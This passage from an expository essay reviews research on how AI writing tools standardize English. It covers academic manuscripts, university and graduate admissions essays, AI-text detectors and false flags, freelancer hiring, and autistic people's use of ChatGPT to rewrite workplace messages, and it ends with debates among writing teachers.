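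Esther Airemionkhale worries that scholars will start trying to meet a standard the software sets. She already avoids *delve* and *underscore* in case reviewers think a chatbot wrote her paper. Sender Dovchin calls the technology a "double-edged sword" because standard English dominates it, but she has noticed little change in the manuscripts she reviews. All five scholars work at universities in wealthy countries, and a researcher in Lagos or Hanoi might give more weight to access.

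Journals were narrowing the norms of academic English long before AI writing assistants. Erdocia points out that some journals' instructions demand "good English," sometimes specifying American or British. He lives in Ireland, where people "avail of" a service, and both AI assistants and human reviewers tell him to write "avail themselves of." If he ignored the software, the reviewer would still object. Editors also influence how authors use the tools. In interviews that Ugwuanyi and colleagues cite, editors of applied linguistics journals mostly limited acceptable use to polishing the language, which is the use that standardizes it.

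Second-language authors want standard English mainly because journals demand it, and that demand probably explains much of the change before 2023. But the tools seem to change more than journals require. A journal is unlikely to ask French authors to use fewer articles, or anyone to write *delve*. Human experts who corrected learners' essays also changed far less than GPT-4o mini did when asked about grammar. An experiment could separate the journals' influence from the tools' by sending reviewers the same manuscript after minimal correction and after a full rewrite. If reviewers rated both versions equally, the extra changes would not benefit authors in review.

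Reviewers may stop rewarding polish. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among preprints with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among preprints that showed signs of AI assistance, the reverse was true. They warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on its authors' reputations and institutions. Researchers at little-known universities would then lose some of the benefit they had gained from the tools.

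## University application essays

Admissions officers read a personal essay mainly to learn about its writer, whereas a journal's reviewers judge research as well as prose. Selective American universities usually ask applicants for at least one personal essay. The Common App, an application form that many colleges share, allows up to 650 words on a topic such as a setback and what the applicant learned from it. In Goffman's terms, applicants "give" an account of the setback and "give off" signs of their schooling and family background through their style.

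Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* that earlier research explained 44 percent of the variation in applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, from counts of different kinds of words in their essays. A chatbot that writes or rewrites an essay changes those counts, and the new counts may suggest a writer from a different background.

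### Whose essays the models' essays resemble

Alvero and colleagues collected about 154,000 essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT's release. Most were by Latino applicants to the University of California, and the rest were by applicants to an engineering school at a private university. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about 26,000 texts answering the same questions. A program measured 76 features of each text, such as its share of verbs, articles and long words.

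For each feature on which two groups of applicants differed, the researchers checked which group's essays were closer to the models'. They measured closeness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. If long words make up less than 15 percent of the text in 60 percent of one group's essays, but in only 25 percent of the models' essays, the gap at that point is 35 percentage points. The test uses the largest such gap anywhere on the scale.

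The models wrote more like applicants with a college-educated parent on 76 to 81 percent of the features that differed by parents' education. On features that differed by neighborhood, they wrote more like applicants from places where more friendships cross class lines 80 to 92 percent of the time. Those places tend to be better off. The models also wrote more like men on 66 to 79 percent of the features that differed by gender.

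A model's writing can be closer to one group's than another's and still be unlike both. If applicants with college-educated parents averaged 18 percent long words, other applicants 17 percent and a model 25 percent, the model would be closer to the first group but would resemble neither. The real results were often like this, with the models further from all the applicants than the groups of applicants were from one another.

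The researchers also matched each generated essay to the most similar human one, using all the features at once. At the private university, applicants with a college-educated parent wrote 93 to 96 percent of the matches but made up 80 percent of the pool. At the University of California, such applicants wrote 44 to 46 percent of the matches and made up 44 percent of the pool, so parents' education made almost no difference. The result for gender depended on the model. Women wrote 62 percent of the California essays, but 72 percent of the matches for GPT-3.5 and 45 percent of those for GPT-4. The evidence that models write like privileged applicants is stronger for some measures and universities than for others.

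An applicant might hope to fix a mismatch by telling the model who they are. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested this with eight models and the essays of 29,232 engineering applicants. Each model answered each applicant's chosen question twice, once with no personal information and once after a description such as "I am a female. I am Asian. I live in Salinas, CA," which also gave the parents' education.

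Adding a description of the applicant hardly changed the style of the models' essays. A model's essays with and without the description had an average semantic similarity of 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for pairs of human essays and 0.85 to 0.86 for a human essay paired with a model's. The models mostly repeated the details from the description. One GPT-4o essay begins "Growing up in Lexington, South Carolina, with my Asian heritage" and goes on to compare the writer to a bridge between cultures. The models also relied on words from the essay questions, such as *challenge* and *growth*, while applicants more often used words such as *year*, *still* and *friend*.

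The researchers found a much weaker resemblance to any one group than the 2024 study had. Their test was also hard, since a person who knew only those four facts could not have written a convincing essay either. A real applicant could paste in notes, an old draft or samples of their own writing, but the researchers did not try this.

Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, trained programs on word counts from the essays of 59,723 University of California applicants to predict three facts about the writer. They then ran the programs on essays by four models. The table compares the real applicants with the programs' predictions for the models' essays.

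| | Applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-educated parent | 51% | 90% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| Private school | 14% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 84% |
| Grades above the median | 50% | 14% | 50% | 7% | 39% |

The programs usually classified the models' essays as written by private-school students with educated parents, but they also predicted below-median grades for three of the four models, so the models were not simply imitating the strongest applicants. The programs were only moderately accurate on human essays, and they had to assign every essay to one of two groups, even if it was unlike anything in their training data.

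Most of the models in the three experiments are now several generations old, and all of them wrote whole essays from a question. An applicant who asks for help with a draft, by contrast, supplies the story and some of the wording, though models that revised students' opinion essays replaced much of the students' wording.

### Essays from poorer and richer applicants

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied how real essays changed across 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school between the 2019–20 and 2023–24 admissions cycles. They used fee waivers, which go to applicants who document financial need, as a sign of low income.

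In 2020, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and wrote simpler prose than other applicants. The gap narrowed over the following years, and faster after 2023, until it had nearly closed. The essays of rejected and successful applicants converged in the same way. Most of the convergence came from changes in the essays of fee-waived and rejected applicants.

Some differences remained among applicants whose 2023–24 essays showed signs of AI use. Average word length was almost identical (4.72 letters for fee-waived applicants and 4.71 for the rest), but fee-waived applicants on average wrote 20 fewer words and scored 5 percent lower on MTLD, the measure of varied vocabulary. These group averages also do not show that any two applicants now sound alike, because the essays within each group may vary as much as before.

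To estimate AI use, the researchers compared each essay with essays from before ChatGPT and with essays that GPT-4o had written. An essay's score is GPT-4o's share of the mixture of the two that fits it best, from 0 for all human to 1 for all GPT-4o. For example, suppose a set of words makes up 1 percent of the text in human essays and 5 percent in GPT-4o's. An essay in which they make up 2 percent would score 0.25, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The real method combines evidence from many words, but essays are short, so a single applicant's score is unreliable, and the researchers use the scores only to compare groups.

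Until 2023, AI-use scores averaged 0.03 to 0.05 for both fee-waived applicants and others, which is mostly error because ChatGPT barely existed. In 2023–24, the average rose to 0.102 for fee-waived applicants and 0.080 for others, a relative gap of 28 percent but a small effect (*d* = 0.15). About 40 percent of each group showed no sign of AI use. The groups differed mainly at the top of the scale, where 22.7 percent of fee-waived applicants and 18.7 percent of others scored above 0.13. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be substituting for the tutors and essay coaches wealthier families can pay for, but they had no data on who had other help.

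Applicants with higher scores were less likely to be admitted or waitlisted, even after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and other background. Compared with similar applicants who scored 0, those who scored 0.13 had about 11 percent lower odds if they were better off and 22 percent lower odds if they had fee waivers.

These percentages are easy to misread because they describe changes in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In 2023–24, 26.3 percent of better-off applicants and 12.3 percent of fee-waived applicants succeeded. From those rates, an 11 percent cut in the odds lowers better-off applicants' success rate to about 24 percent, and a 22 percent cut lowers fee-waived applicants' rate to about 10 percent. Each group loses a little over two percentage points, but fee-waived applicants lose a much larger share of their original chance, about a fifth.

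### Why the researchers do not blame AI

Lee and colleagues do not conclude that AI use caused these rejections. They could not observe who had used a chatbot, and applicants who rely on one may differ in ways that grades and test scores do not capture. For instance, an applicant with few activities to describe might ask a chatbot for more help and also have a weaker application.

They also compared the two groups' success rates before and after ChatGPT arrived. The rate for better-off applicants rose from 23.6 to 26.3 percent, while the rate for fee-waived applicants fell from 12.9 to 12.3 percent, so the gap widened by 3.3 percentage points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, measures ChatGPT's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

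The researchers tested that assumption by comparing each cycle with the next. Fee-waived applicants lost significant ground only between the 2021–22 and 2022–23 cycles, before estimated AI use had risen. The 2022–23 deadline was January 1, 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, when use rose sharply, the gap did not change detectably. The researchers suspect that the earlier shift came from the end of pandemic test-optional policies, which had helped poorer applicants. The Supreme Court's June 2023 decision restricting the use of race in admissions could also affect the two groups differently.

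These checks show that the wider gap is not evidence against chatbots, but they do not explain why higher scores were associated with lower chances of admission within the 2023–24 cycle. Admissions officers may have recognized AI prose and disliked it, or the applicants who used AI most may have had weaker applications for other reasons. Telling these explanations apart requires more information about each applicant.

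### The admissions penalty

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses the full files of 7,462 people who applied to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. Starting in 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, labeled at least one essay as AI-written for 22 percent of applicants in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and 56 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure was 69 percent for international applicants and 39 percent for domestic ones. GPTZero's label also covers text that a person wrote and an AI then rewrote, so it does not distinguish applicants who had a chatbot polish a finished draft from those who submitted a chatbot's answer to the essay question, though both broke this program's rules.

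The essays improved after ChatGPT's release. A language model scored them on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and voice, and the researchers weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers. The weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings. The largest gains were in grammar, style and clarity, and by 2025 they were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Scores for content, such as evidence of leadership, also rose, but some had started rising before ChatGPT. The model may also overrate prose that another model has polished, which would exaggerate the gains.

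The program admitted AI users less often in 2023 and 2024, although their essays were better. Before any adjustment, each additional AI-written essay was associated with an admission rate 7.7 percentage points lower. Much of that gap could reflect weaker grades or less experience, so the researchers used double machine learning to account for about 400 facts about each applicant, including test scores, course grades, work history and the strength of recommendation letters.

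The method has three steps. One program predicts, from those facts, how many AI-written essays an applicant would submit. A second predicts the applicant's chance of admission from the same facts. The researchers then subtract both predictions from what really happened and check whether people with more AI-written essays than expected were less successful than expected:

effect per essay = sum of (extra essays × extra success) / sum of (extra essays)²

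Suppose a model predicts that Ana and Ben each have a 40 percent chance of admission and will each submit one AI-written essay. Ana submits three and is rejected, so her extra essays are 2 and her extra success is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Ben submits none and is admitted, so his figures are −1 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The estimated effect is (2 × −0.4 + −1 × 0.6) / (2² + (−1)²) = −0.28, a drop of 28 percentage points for each additional essay. An estimate from two people is very unreliable, but chance differences in individual decisions tend to cancel out across a large pool of applicants. The programs that make each prediction learn only from other applicants, so they cannot memorize the answer.

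The estimated penalty was 1.5 points per essay, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. People who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so their typical total penalty was about 3.5 points. Most of the original 7.7-point gap therefore came from other differences between the applicants. The estimate using a second detector, Pangram, was 1.6 points per essay.

The 1.5-point penalty already includes any benefit from better writing. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, which is roughly the gap between an AI-written essay and an equally good human one. They treat this larger figure more cautiously because AI use affects essay quality, so adjusting for quality can bias the result.

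The method cannot adjust for anything missing from the files. If people who cared less about the program were more likely to use a chatbot, and officers sensed this in some way the 400 measures did not capture, the estimate would be too large. Isley and colleagues also report a single penalty for all applicants. International applicants gained the most in quality, so the net penalty for them could be smaller than average, or larger if officers were more suspicious of their polished English.

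### What the admissions officers noticed

The program did not screen essays with a detector, so any penalty for AI writing had to come from readers. Isley and colleagues gave five of its officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labeled AI-written. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written on six-point scales. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, their ratings would correctly identify the AI-written one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

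The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written. Each step up the suspicion scale went with a quality mark 0.13 points lower, or 0.11 to 0.12 points lower after adjustment for the essay's measured quality. GPTZero's label made no detectable difference to marks after adjustment for suspicion. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written. If suspicion lowers marks, some people who wrote their own essays are receiving lower marks because of it.

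The experiment does not show whether suspecting AI use led officers to rate an essay lower or the low opinion came first. Officers gave both ratings after reading an essay, and one who found it dull or generic might have concluded that a machine wrote it. In that case, an honest applicant with a conventional style would get a low mark and be suspected of cheating for the same reason.

Both admissions studies cover a single program. Together, their results suggest that heavy AI use was unlikely to have given applicants a large advantage in 2023 and 2024, even though the models' essays often resemble those of privileged applicants. Admissions officers may read that style differently as they become familiar with it from chatbots. The policy program changed its admissions process in 2025 after seeing the results, so the researchers did not estimate a penalty for that year.

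### Detectors and false accusations

Detection software could replace admissions officers' guesses about whether AI wrote an essay, but it may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of these essays, compared with 5.1 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors.

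The explanation at the time was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. Models tend to write predictable text, so some detectors treated predictability as a sign of machine writing. Learners with a small vocabulary also write predictably. But the students who wrote the two sets of essays differed in age and task as well as first language.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite: essays by second-language writers were harder to predict than those by native speakers. They explain that a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English, so errors had the larger effect. They found no systematic bias against second-language writers in three kinds of detector. But a detector without this bias can still fail on an unfamiliar kind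 of text. One of the three, a simple program trained mostly on news and magazine articles, flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 as AI-written, before ChatGPT existed.

If the Czech explanation is right and errors make a text look human, an English learner who corrects the errors but keeps the simple vocabulary should look more like a machine. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found this for some detectors but not others. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by second-language writers, each with a version edited by a human professional, and tested 13 freely available detectors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 percent of the originals and 32 percent of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 17 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the edited versions. Hiring a human editor could therefore raise or lower a writer's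 risk of being flagged, depending on the detector.

The share of human-written manuscripts flagged ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on which of the 13 detectors was used. The detectors that flagged nearly everything may have had cutoffs poorly suited to academic prose. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their results don't show that second-language writers are flagged more often. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

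Isley and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on applicants, because they ran commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay. Nearly all the flags from 2020 to 2022 must be mistakes.

| Detector and setting | 2020 to 2022, by year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI written" with high confidence | 0.5 to 1.4% | 56.1% |
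| GPTZero, "AI written" or "mixed," any confidence | 4.7 to 6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.2 to 0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3 to 11.9% | 63.0% |

They found no evidence that the detectors made more mistakes on international applicants or on people who had taken an English test. This contradicts the 2023 result, most likely because the detectors improved. But at the strictest setting GPTZero wrongly flagged only a few dozen applicants over the three years, too few to reveal a small difference between groups. The graduate program was also competitive, so its applicants probably had more advanced English than many TOEFL takers.

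Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a statement by Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, that its tool flagged second-language writers significantly more often only in texts shorter than the company's recommended minimum of 300 words. Some of the policy program's essays could be that short. The paper also cites anecdotes, but no measurements, suggesting that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

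The choice of detector setting affects far more people than any remaining bias that Isley and colleagues could have missed. Among 1,000 applicants who wrote every word themselves, Pangram's stricter setting would wrongly flag two to five, and its looser one 63 to 119. An admissions office that wanted to catch people who used AI for only part of an essay would be tempted to use the looser setting. A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but a detector gives only a label and a score, so a wrongly flagged applicant has no specific evidence to dispute.

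An AI detector can flag an essay correctly and still lead to an unfair accusation. If a second-language writer drafts an essay alone and then has a chatbot rewrite it, the detector may label it "AI written," and an admissions officer may conclude that the story is invented too. The applicant could respond with the original draft, if they kept it, but a detector that receives only the submitted essay cannot show that the draft existed.

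## Job applications and messages at work

Like admissions officers, employers judge applicants partly by their writing, but employers also find out later how well the people they hired can do the job. Hiring is therefore a good place to study whether conventional English helps applicants get jobs and whether employers lose anything by rewarding it.

### An experiment with jobseekers' résumés

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as design, office support and programming. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people began to register as jobseekers, and the researchers randomly gave half of them a writing tool. As they filled in the profile that serves as their résumé, the tool underlined errors and awkward phrases and suggested replacements,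 such as "Tiny rooms" for "Rooms that are tiny," but it could not write new text on request.

About 195,000 of these people completed a profile that the marketplace approved. The profiles averaged 70 words, and those from the group with the tool had 5 percent fewer errors per word. People with the tool applied for no more jobs and asked for no more money than the others, so any difference in hiring had to come from how employers reacted to the profiles.

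Within a month, employers had hired 3.09 percent of the people without the tool and 3.34 percent of those with it. This is a relative increase of 8 percent, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 percent, or about one extra hire for every 400 people. The effect is large for such a small change in the text, especially since the group with the tool includes people who ignored its suggestions.

More than 80 percent of the jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. The tool removed more errors from their profiles than from those of jobseekers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but it raised both groups' chances of being hired by similar proportions (8.4 and 7.35 percent). According to the paper's first version, employers hired about 2.6 percent of the first group and 5.1 percent of the second without the tool. With it, the rates rise to roughly 2.9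 and 5.5 percent, so the gap did not close.

About a quarter of the jobseekers were in India, but the researchers did not record which suggestions people accepted, so nobody knows whether the tool also removed features of Indian English. They also could not tell how many of the extra hires displaced other applicants. Two of the three researchers received funding from the marketplace, according to the version published in Management Science.

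### Were employers disappointed?

Better writing could help applicants by making their skills easier to see, which Wiles and colleagues call the "clarity view," or because employers may treat it as a sign of a capable worker, which they call the "signaling view." If employers rely on that sign and a tool helps less capable applicants write well, employers should end up with worse workers and notice.

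Employers privately rated each worker out of ten at the end of a job. Workers who had the tool averaged 8.56 and the others 8.63, a difference that could be due to chance. Employers also rehired both groups equally often. The researchers conclude that the clarity view fits these results better.

The ratings are a weaker test than they look, because most of the people hired in the group with the tool would have found work anyway. Only about one in 13 owed the job to the tool, so even if those people were much worse, the group's average would barely move. The researchers give a formula for the average rating of the extra hires alone. With an 8 percent increase in hiring, it becomes

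extra hires' rating = (8.556 × 1.08 − 8.633) / 0.08 ≈ 7.6

That is a full point below the usual rating, with a margin of error of more than two points in either direction, so the extra hires may have been as good as everyone else or considerably worse. The study does not show that employers were disappointed, but it could easily have missed their disappointment.

The effect on pay is uncertain too. Workers with the tool earned an average of $19.01 an hour, compared with $17.25 for the others, a 10 percent difference that barely reaches statistical significance. Since people with the tool did not ask for more money, the researchers attribute the difference to a change in who was hired. But if the tool's only effect had been to add 8 percent more hires, those extra people would have had to earn about $41 an hour to raise the average that much. More likely, employers also chose different people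 from among those they would have considered anyway, or chance exaggerated the difference. The result does not mean that correcting a résumé would raise a given person's pay by 10 percent.

### When everyone has the tool

In 2021 the tool only corrected text, and most competing applicants did not have it. The first version of the paper predicted that more capable software would "ruin" writing as a signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short jobs and send each employer a brief proposal, much like a cover letter.

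They build on a theory by the economist Michael Spence, in which a signal is informative if it costs capable people less. Suppose a proposal tailored to the job is worth $30 to any applicant because it improves the chance of being hired. Writing one takes a strong programmer $10 worth of time and a weak one $50 worth. Only the strong programmer will write one, so the employer can tell them apart even if the proposal contains no proof of skill. If a chatbot lets both write one for $1, both will, and the employer can no longer use proposals to tell them apart.

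Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job posting, and used click data to measure how long applicants spent on it. Before chatbots spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals had taken more effort, and their writers were more likely to complete the job successfully.

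Afterward, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers modeled the market using data from before chatbots, then simulated it without proposals. Employers had to choose by price and visible facts such as reputation, which are weak signs of ability. They hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average pay fell by 5 percent. The simulation assumes the extreme case, in which proposals are worthless. Real employers may still learn something from proposals, or turn to interviews and tests.

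These results concern tailoring, not standard English, so they don't show that employers have stopped caring about grammar. The theory also rests on the assumption that writing takes less effort for people who are better at the job. A skilled programmer who finds it hard to write in English doesn't fit that assumption, and may have looked less able than they were. A chatbot helps this programmer but takes away an advantage from a skilled programmer who writes easily.

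### Software that prefers its own style

Many employers now have language models screen applications before a person reads them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this favors applicants who use the same software as the employer. The researchers had several models, including GPT-4o, rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. The models then judged the versions against each other.

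Most models strongly preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Scores on the paper's measure of this bias ranged from 67 to 82 percent. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

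The models were less consistent when comparing their own versions with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference. Applicants may therefore not need to guess which model an employer uses, because much of the advantage could come from sounding like a language model of any kind.

Nobody has shown that real employers' systems behave this way, and the models tested are no longer current. The bias also shrank by 17 to 63 percent when the researchers told the model to ignore who had written the résumé, or combined its vote with those of smaller models. But the experiment gives applicants a stronger reason to conform than any human preference for good grammar does, because correcting a résumé's errors might not be enough. The applicant's own ordinary, correct sentences could also count against it.

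### Whom people suspect of using AI

An applicant who gets past the software may still have to convince a person, and people tend to rate writing lower if they think AI wrote it. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether people suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Each participant saw profiles of four invented freelancers, with names, photographs and a sample press release, and judged whether AI had written the sample, how good it was and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

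People had written all the press releases, but the researchers altered half of them to sound like AI by adding wordy sentences and rarer words. For example, "Meet friendly villagers along the way" became "Encounter affable villagers." The table shows how often participants in each of the three experiments thought the text was AI-generated.

| Comparison | Share suspected | Participants |
|---|---|---|
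| White men / White women | 42.2% / 35.3% | 334 |
| White men / Black men | 40.2% / 37.2% | 334 |
| White American men / East Asian men | 35.1% / 42.0% | 272 |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant and appeared only in the samples altered to sound like AI. The gap between Black and White men was not significant. The gap for East Asian men was significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers accounted for writing style. They suggest that participants associated men and East Asian people with technology, or assumed the East Asian freelancers needed help with English.

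These differences are fragile, because the share of White men suspected ranged from 35.1 to 42.2 percent across the three experiments, even though all three used the same two names, Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer. That range is as large as the gap between men and women. Each experiment had different participants, who compared these men with different groups, so the range does not invalidate the comparisons within each experiment. It does suggest that suspicion depends heavily on circumstances.

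Ratings varied much more with suspicion of AI use than with the freelancer's group. Participants put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they were confident that a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were confident that AI had. As with the admissions officers, some of them may have disliked the text first and suspected AI afterward. At the same level of suspicion, no group received lower ratings for quality or hiring. A group that readers suspect seven percentage points more often would still lose perhaps two or three points out of 100 on average.

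Participants also had no reliable way of telling whether freelancers had used AI. Some took grammar mistakes as evidence of AI, and others as evidence of a human writer. The researchers had told them that the freelancers might have used AI, which probably made them more suspicious than an ordinary employer would be.

The evidence has large gaps. Kadoma and colleagues chose Black and White names that suggest high social status, so they did not test class, and nothing in their profiles indicated sexuality. All the women in the profiles were White, and all the East Asian freelancers were men. The studies of résumés, proposals and screening software did not set out to compare applicants by class or sexuality either. The experiment on gender tested only whom readers suspect of using AI, so it can't show whether assistants change women's job applications more than men's, or whether either group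 benefits more from the changes.

### Advice for autistic workers

Many autistic people find that colleagues misread their messages. Some respond by masking, which means suppressing autistic traits to fit in. Masking resembles code-switching, but it may involve eye contact, facial expressions and how directly a person speaks as well as language. A chatbot can help by explaining what other people expect or by rewriting messages to meet those expectations.

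Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, studied the first kind of help with 11 autistic adults who had work experience. One said that when she asks for specifics, colleagues think she needs "more hand-holding," although she only needs a better description of the task. Participants took their questions about work to Paprika, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and Pepper, a graduate student posing as a chatbot.

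Nine of the 11 preferred Paprika. They rated its helpfulness 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for Pepper. Most praised its clear, numbered layout and its speed, and six valued being able to ask in private. One liked its manner, saying, "It's awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot." Several had no one else to ask, or had confided in relatives and found the response hurtful. The two who preferred Pepper wanted to be sure their own voice came across when they resolved a conflict.

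The researchers then showed the conversations to a counselor who prepares neurodivergent people (those with autism or other conditions that affect how they think or communicate) for work. She found much of the chatbot's advice similar to her own, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute "perfect." But she thought the advice was often written as if for people without such conditions. For instance, it told users to "be approachable" without saying how, which an autistic person may find hard to work out. It also seemed to be written as if every difficult meeting would go well.

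She also objected to some advice against conforming. When the chatbot told someone to embrace their unique qualities, she warned that many autistic people have found that being themselves at work causes trouble. Jang and colleagues worried about advice that would require masking, such as maintaining eye contact and smiling. The chatbot gave this advice less often, but still gave it, when participants said they were autistic.

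The study is too small to show how many autistic workers would prefer a chatbot, and the human alternative was a student with three years of work experience, not a trained coach. Nobody checked whether participants followed the advice or what happened if they did. Much of what participants liked was the way the chatbot gave advice, so they could be right that it was easier to use even if the counselor was right that some of the advice would fail. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but people still choose advisers for patience and privacy, and a better model would not necessarily change that.

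### Rewriting messages to hide autistic traits

Autistic people also have chatbots rewrite what they send. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT by people who described themselves as autistic, published on Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025. One person wanted to tell a colleague, "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week," and to add that the users were furious. ChatGPT's version explained that the writer's part of the system was working correctly and ended, "I'll need you to take the lead on resolving it."

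This message is calmer and still makes a clear demand, and many people who are not autistic would also have revised the first one before sending it. But the passage the researchers quote no longer mentions the three earlier messages or the angry users. The change may help a writer who needs a repair by Friday get it sooner, but it is a loss if the writer needs a record of being ignored.

Users said they wanted the conventional version because it protected their standing at work and spared them having to work out the right tone. One person used ChatGPT "to sound less like an AI," which is a reasonable concern if readers do mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's. Others found it a relief to talk to the chatbot itself because it does not take offense at bluntness, and one wrote, "I don't have to mask with an AI."

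Others worried about this convenience. One person said they used ChatGPT more and more because it got good results, until they could not send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were interacting with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking." Another warned that relying on it means "minimizing your unique voice." Ma and colleagues argue that each successful message can lead users to believe that their natural way of writing is inadequate.

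As with code-switching, the effect depends largely on how the person wrote before. Someone who used to spend an hour softening each email now masks with less effort, while someone who sent blunt messages to colleagues who didn't mind them has started masking unnecessarily. The posts describe both relief and dependence, but it is unclear how common either is because the researchers grouped the posts by theme and did not report how many people expressed each view. People who post about a chatbot also probably have stronger feelings about it than most users, and no one has followed autistic users over time to see whether their confidence or their unaided writing changes.

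Some autistic people fear that a model will stigmatize them if they disclose their autism, according to *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of stereotypes in AI advice. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 showed bias against résumés that mention disabilities, including autism. Applicants who expect a model to read their résumé therefore have a reason to leave autism out, however they feel about masking.

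Most of these tools leave all the adapting to the autistic person, much as Lippi-Green's listeners left the work of understanding to the speaker with the accent. *NeuroBridge* (2025) instead describes a system that uses a language model to help neurotypical people understand autistic ways of expressing things and see how their own behavior affects the conversation. A colleague who has learned that a blunt email is not meant as an insult may no longer need a more polite version.

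## What an editing tool should do with a writer's style

American writing teachers have argued for more than fifty years about whether writers should adapt to readers or readers to writers. Most of their arguments also apply to editing software. But teachers want students to learn to write well on their own, while a tool only has to improve the message it receives, and the user may never learn what it changed.

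### The dispute among teachers

In April 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, a national organization of college writing teachers, adopted the resolution *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974). The organization's members affirmed students' right to the dialects they grew up with, called a standard American dialect a myth, and described any claim that a dialect is unacceptable as one social group's attempt to dominate another. That November the parent organization, the National Council of Teachers of English, passed a milder version. NCTE (1974) affirmed students' right to the dialect of their family and community and to their own way of using language, but also wanted them to have the chance to learn "written edited American English."

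Zorn (2010) considered the resolution well-meant but thought it offered poor and minority students underachievement instead of help. Critics also see a contradiction, since colleges expect standard English and employ writing teachers to teach it. That objection fits the short resolution better than the long background statement published with it. The statement recommends that teachers tell students which jobs require formal writing, and it distinguishes between helping a student master edited English and punishing the student for using anything else. It also points out that today's students will become employers, so a teacher who accommodates employers' prejudices helps to pass them on.

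The best-known case for teaching standard English directly is "The Silenced Dialogue," a 1988 essay by Lisa Delpit, a Black educator. Delpit argued that schools reward a "culture of power" with its own codes for talking, writing and behaving, which middle-class children learn at home. When teachers avoid stating the rules in the hope that students will find their own voices, everyone else has to guess them. The Nation's *An Interview With Lisa Delpit on Educating ‘Other People’s Children’* describes the essay as a challenge to deliberately unstructured methods, such as "process, not product," that put poor, nonwhite children at a greater disadvantage.

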